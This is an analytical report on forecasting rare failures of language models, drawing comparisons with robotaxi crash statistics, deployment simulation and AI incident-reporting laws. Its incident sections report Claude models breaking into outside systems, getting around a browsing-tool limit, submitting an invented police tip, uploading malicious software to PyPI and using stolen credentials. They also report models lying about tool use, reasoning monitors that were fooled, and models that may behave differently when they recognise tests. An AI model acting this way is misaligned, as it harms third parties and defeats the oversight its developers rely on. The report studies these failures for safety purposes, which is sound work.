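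Finally, Angell and colleagues used 30 per cent of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were close. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test queries with a probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds τ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n .$$

This test was easy because the split was random. Nearly every request had some rewordings on each side, so the "unseen" queries were mostly new versions of ones already measured. The formula also does not extrapolate. If no test query exceeds τ, then $F(\tau) = 1$ and the forecast risk is zero, however large $n$ is.

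### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because few queries can cause it or because the model seldom gives the bad answer to a query that can. Angell and colleagues mainly studied the second case, while Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the first in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a random input would lead to one particular token in small models that always pick the most likely next token. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, with a method that extrapolates from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. Importance sampling did better, and both beat ordinary sampling.

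Newer work aims to estimate rarer events and use less computation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered one, and repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event.

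*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post from May 2026, reports an even larger saving on one small model by mixing it with another model and extrapolating. A reader's comment describes how such a method could fail. Suppose a model can insult the user with either of two words, and the second model in the mixture favours only the first word. As the second model's share grows, only the first word becomes more common, so the extrapolation misses insults that use the other word.

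### Forecasts checked against real use

All these studies compare a forecast with a larger test, but OpenAI has compared forecasts with what its models later did in ChatGPT. Some of its researchers described the approach in December 2025. The fullest results are in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

The method takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The share of replies with each behaviour is the forecast for the new model. The method doesn't show how the conversation would have continued, a limit it shares with driving tests that score a single planned path.

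OpenAI publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The team revised them in April, after the model's release but before looking at its behaviour, and later corrected two errors in the figures it used for comparison. The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
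| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Most forecasts across three releases came within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas repeating the previous model's rate would have been off by a factor of about three.

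The simulation was more accurate than repeating the old rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it did no better on the registered overall measure. Williams and colleagues point out that it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong wherever a large change occurred. A fairer argument for simulation is that it can forecast a change at all, as it correctly did for the threefold rise in lying about tools.

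The team found that the largest errors arose because the simulated setting, including its tools, didn't match the real one closely enough. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A change in what users asked can't have been the main cause, because the largest errors remained when GPT-5.4 continued conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4 itself. In a later experiment on coding work inside OpenAI, the researchers improved the simulated tool responses until a model asked to pick out the real recording chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

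These results support forecasting from recent conversations, but only for fairly common failures. Even the extremism rate, one of the lowest, is 46 per million replies. The researchers also searched a sample of about 700,000 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, with a detection threshold of about 0.003 per cent. A behaviour just below that threshold would still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion replies. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of missing it is about 90 per cent. OpenAI would have to add extrapolation or importance sampling to forecast failures that rare, and it has not yet tested either against real use.

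### Whether test queries resemble real ones

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Whether this is true depends partly on where the test queries come from, since developers often write prompts specifically to provoke failures, and a model may recognise these as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the recordings from each group of traditional tests, but 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores are too low at every point on the line, and so is the extrapolation.

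Real conversations fit the assumption better, but they change too. While a single model was in use, its rates of unwanted behaviour often varied more from week to week than they changed with the next release, although updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of older chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents public data as a way for outsiders to make such forecasts without a company's logs. The private sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and software that uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

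Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of queries can be almost identical by standard measures and yet differ by any amount in the risk of their worst queries, if the deployment is large enough. Replacing one query in a million barely changes an average, but it adds 1,000 new queries to a deployment of a billion, and any of those could be the worst.

### When a new kind of query appears

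As with rare driving scenes, a small sample can miss a kind of query even when the distributions match exactly. In the earlier example, 1,000 test queries gave a forecast of 1.7 per cent for the worst of 100,000. Suppose that one query in 5,000 is of a different kind, to which the model responds harmfully half the time. There is about an 82 per cent chance that the test set contains none of these. The deployment will contain about 20 and produce about 10 failures, compared with the line's forecast of 0.1. Fitting the line more carefully wouldn't help, because the ordinary queries carry no information about the different kind.

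Schwarzer and Niekum found errors in this direction on real prompts. For WildChat messages marked as toxic, they measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the result for 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only eight times as large.

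Jones and colleagues had mostly erred in the other direction. The prompts may explain the difference, since Jones and colleagues used a single set of instructions to generate all their queries on a given topic, while WildChat's came from many people with different aims. If so, the 72 per cent success rate is probably too optimistic for ordinary traffic.

In a controlled experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum gave a model a secret password and attacked it with several families of prompts. When they drew the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. As a remedy, they trained the model until its riskiest queries followed the line, which reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. But the training needs examples of the rare kind of prompt, so it can't prepare a model for a kind that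 nobody has collected.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt their queries to a model and that users find new tasks for more capable ones. They suggest continuing to measure the riskiest queries after release and updating the forecast as new data arrive. In the example, the first query of the new kind would have a 50 per cent probability of producing a harmful answer, so measuring it would reveal the risk immediately, even if the user received a harmless answer. Because estimating that probability can take hundreds of answers to each query, a developer would need a first check that uses little compute to decide which queries to measure. That check would have to work on a previously unseen kind of query.

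## Which lessons from driving apply to general-purpose models

A crash-risk estimate divides past failures by miles driven and assumes that future miles will be similar. The equivalent estimate for a language model divides failures by queries, but its validity depends on eight conditions that driving meets at least roughly and general-purpose models often don't.

| Condition | Driving | General-purpose model | Effect on a driving-style estimate |
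|---|---|---|---|
| Countable exposure | Miles | Queries or tasks of very different sizes | Undefined until someone picks a unit |
| Agreed definition of failure | A crash | Depends on the task and the judge | Undefined |
| Bounded operating domain | Approved roads, speeds and weather | None | Too low |
| Human benchmark | Human crashes per mile | Only for particular tasks | Comparison with people undefined |
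| Safe fallback | Stopping | Refusing or asking, but agents may be unable to stop safely | Harm too high for chat, too low for some agents |
| Unchanging system | Roughly true between updates | Instructions and tools change too | Wrong in either direction |
| No deliberate search for failures | Mostly true | False | Too low |
| Limited harm per failure | Usually a few people | No fixed limit | Expected harm too low |

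### Choosing what to count

A mile of driving is much the same from one month to the next, but queries to a general-purpose model vary widely. One may be a request for a synonym, while another may start an agent that works alone for a day, so the choice of unit can change a failure rate enormously. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

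| Transcripts counted | Number | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the widest search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
| Those that a first scan flagged for closer review | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Security exercises with possible internet access, from an earlier search | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |

When Anthropic built a simulated version of such an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The 80 per cent figure applies to one rare situation, whereas the 1 in 120 million figure depends on the mix of work that Anthropic happened to search. To forecast incidents elsewhere, a developer would need to know how often that situation arises there.

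Failures are also harder to define for general-purpose models than for cars. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) defines a crash broadly as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car counts as involved even if its braking or steering only contributed to somebody else's collision.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers actions of very different severity. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites (including an invented tip to a police department), reached data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a limit in its browsing tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. A strict evaluator might count all of them as failures, while a lenient one might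 count only the software exploit and the form submissions.

The October report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. The "4" in that title is the number of categories. The report is compatible with very different rates, since forty cases could have occurred in 10,000 runs (0.4 per cent) or in 400 million (one in ten million).

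Developers can publish failure rates when they monitor a defined set of outputs. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports circumvention of restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model's responses and clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002 per cent. At those limits, a billion responses would still include 100,000 circumventions and 2,000 clearly dishonest answers, not counting any that the monitoring missed.

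### Who uses the system, and for what

A robotaxi company decides which streets its cars use, but a general-purpose model receives whatever people send it, and people find new uses as models improve. Each new use is like opening service in another city, because it raises the chance that an input is unlike any seen before. A failure rate measured on last year's queries will therefore tend to underestimate this year's, unless the model has improved enough to compensate.

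Developers can temporarily limit the conditions a system operates in. According to Rijo, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring was reliable. Waymo similarly took its cars off freeways. Anthropic says the new tool blocked every case in the October report, but Waymo's repeated freeway recalls suggest caution about fixes that have passed tests only on known failures.

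Some users of language models also look for failures on purpose, whereas few people on the road want to cause a collision that involves them. Suppose one ordinary query in 100 million triggers a harmful answer, so a developer expects 10 failures in a billion queries. If somebody publishes the trigger and 10,000 people try it once each, there will be about 10,000 failures, a thousand times the forecast. The developer can block a published trigger quickly and can hire people to search for triggers before release, but ordinary queries will still be a poor sample of hostile ones.

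A human benchmark also needs a shared unit. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026. No such rate exists for everything people might ask a language model to do. A company can create one for a single job, such as sorting invoices, by having clerks sort the same invoices, but the result would not predict how well the model handles medical questions.

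### Stopping, updating and the size of the harm

A car that can't interpret a scene can often stop, but stopping isn't always safe. Robotaxis have been stranded on freeways in Wuhan, and a stationary car can block a fire engine. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US transport department has urged developers to fix such interference with first responders.

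A chatbot has a better fallback than a car, since it can decline or ask what the user meant with little downside. An estimate that assumes a chatbot's failures are as harmful as a car's would exaggerate the harm. An agent halfway through moving a company's files, however, may leave things worse if it stops, or may have no way to stop. In one of the four incidents, according to Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

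Software updates also make driving estimates less reliable, but a fleet usually runs the same few releases on the same kind of car. Businesses give one language model thousands of different combinations of instructions and tools, and the model behaves somewhat differently with each. OpenAI's largest forecasting error, for example, came mainly from simulated tools that differed from the real ones. Changing the tools can make a failure more or less common, so it is hard to predict whether an estimate will be too high or too low.

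Driving and general-purpose models may differ most in how much harm one failure can do. Most crashes hurt few people or none, so the crash rate is a reasonable guide to total harm. Suppose that, out of a billion queries to a model, one in 1,000 causes $100 of damage and a single query causes $1 billion. The common failures cost $100 million in total, so the single failure accounts for 91 per cent of the damage. A test of a million queries drawn at random from that billion would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including it.

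Harm can also spread beyond the task. In the most serious incident Anthropic assessed, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to access a security company's database.

### A thousand copies of one system

An average failure rate also leaves out whether copies fail together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a system, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in one day is

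$$P(X \ge 10) = \sum_{k=10}^{1000} \binom{1000}{k} (0.001)^k (0.999)^{1000-k} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-7} ,$$

or about one in ten million. If instead every copy fails on the same trigger, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day. The middle column below shows a mixed case, in which each copy has a 0.09 per cent chance of failing by itself and a shared trigger adds 0.01 per cent.

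| | Independent | Mixed | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a day | 63% | 59% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more in a day | about 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If a shared trigger causes a tenth of the failures and the rest are independent, a day with ten or more failures is about 900 times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent. On most days, an operator could hardly tell the two cases apart.

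A fully shared trigger can also make a fleet look much safer than it is. The chance of 100 days without any failure is about 90 per cent. Counting those days as 100,000 separate trials, one per car per day, would give a zero-failure upper bound of 0.003 per cent per day, 33 times below the true rate of 0.1 per cent. Counting them as 100 trials gives a bound of 3 per cent, which is correct but not very useful.

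If every failure does the same amount of harm, correlation between failures doesn't change the expected total harm. But failures can do more harm when they happen together, since a city can probably tow one stranded car a day but not 1,000 at once.

Language models fall somewhere between failing independently and failing all together. All copies of a model have the same weights, but they receive different queries and choose their words partly at random. A faulty update or a widely read web page with hidden instructions could reach many copies at once. The four incidents that Anthropic assessed were clustered, much like the robotaxis' entries into closed lanes. All came from exercises built by one partner, and in one incident, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real target.

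A safeguard can share the fault of the system it watches. Tesla's degradation detection has this kind of weakness, and so do the monitors Anthropic tested that read a model's written reasoning after the event. Those monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

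### What incident reports leave out

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* doesn't require companies to report their mileage or fleet size. Companies can also ask the agency to withhold the software version, the crash description, and whether the car was inside its operating domain. A researcher would need all three to separate perception failures from other causes.

In March 2026, a commenter objected that the definition of a crash mixes preventable failures with events such as a rear-end collision with a stationary car, and proposed narrower categories and normalised figures (omb.report, 2026). In May, NHTSA left the order unchanged, describing it as an early-warning mechanism, and declined to require near-miss reports because of the extra burden. A separate rule may eventually help, since the Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA measure that would identify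 ways to predict and track the safety of automated driving.

Two US states now have reporting laws for the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four items for an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California's list, which Counsel Stack reproduces, has the same four items. Neither list includes the number of queries, users or runs.

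| | NHTSA crash order | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for others | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent harm | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Exposure figure required | No | No | No |
| What the public sees | Individual reports, partly redacted | Anonymised annual reports, due to begin by January 2027 | Anonymised annual reports from January 2028 |

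The law firm Fisher Phillips gives the dates and deadlines for California. California's bill exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, according to the text on the site of another law firm, Sidley. New York has a similar exemption.

The harm required to trigger a report is also far greater than a dented bumper. Under the RAISE Act, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The remaining kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to evade control, in a way that materially raises such a risk. None of the cases in Anthropic's October report seems to qualify. Developers will therefore have to report few of the minor failures that could serve as early evidence of a serious one under these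 laws.

Even a year without a critical incident would be weak evidence that such incidents are rare. If ten developers each had such a year, and their failures were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound would still be about 0.3 critical incidents per developer per year.

A low count could also mean that a developer hasn't looked very hard. NHTSA warns that a carmaker with good remote data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Similarly, Anthropic missed its fourth incident in a first search and found it in August while gathering transcripts for an outside investigator. New York's deadline starts only when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. Requiring developers to state how many transcripts they searched, and how they chose them, would make their counts easier to interpret.

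### Three conclusions people could draw from driving

A pessimist can argue from driving that rare errors persist despite enormous investment. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua provide the theory behind this argument, and examples from the road include Tesla's crashes in glare and fog and the Waymo cars that entered closed lanes again after repairs.

But a fault can recur for years while becoming steadily rarer, and we can't tell whether that happened in these cases without knowing the number of encounters. Progress on unfamiliar tasks also isn't always slow. ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, rose rapidly during 2026. The pessimistic view is more useful as a warning about individual repairs, because fixing one cause of a failure often leaves others that lead to the same result.

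Waymo draws a more hopeful lesson from its own cars, that a system can be much safer than people despite its odd mistakes. Teoh and colleagues' independent comparison supports this for crashes up to 2024. People make rare errors as well as common ones, so waiting until a machine can handle every corner case could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

For general-purpose models, this argument holds only to the extent that the conditions behind Waymo's result do. A company that uses a model only to sort invoices meets most of them: the inputs are similar, the work comes in countable units, the model can be compared with clerks, and one mistake can do only limited damage. If the company gives the same model control of its servers, nearly all of these conditions no longer hold, and a good average no longer rules out an unacceptable worst case.

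General-purpose models may also generalise too differently from driving systems for either lesson to apply. The best support is the experiment by Cagnetta and colleagues in which shared structure removed the tail's effect on the overall learning rate for next-token prediction. A language model can also look up a fact, write a program or reason for an hour, whereas a car may have less than half a second to detect a child.

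The Mythos 5 incident is evidence that some lessons from driving apply to general-purpose models. The model was doing a familiar kind of exercise, except that it had a real internet connection, and it kept interpreting signs of the real internet as part of a simulation. Anthropic showed the same outputs to separate copies of the model without the earlier context, and those copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Vision-language models made a similar mistake when they counted two legs on a three-legged bird.

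Mythos 5 failed partly because it misread the evidence, but better recognition alone might not have prevented the failure, as with Waymo's cars in floodwater. When Anthropic edited the record to make the real connection more obvious, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so its pre-release checks gave no warning. It calls designing tests that represent real use an open research problem. OpenAI's replayed conversations partly solve this for chat, but an agent that works for 34 hours on systems nobody chose in advance is much harder to replay.
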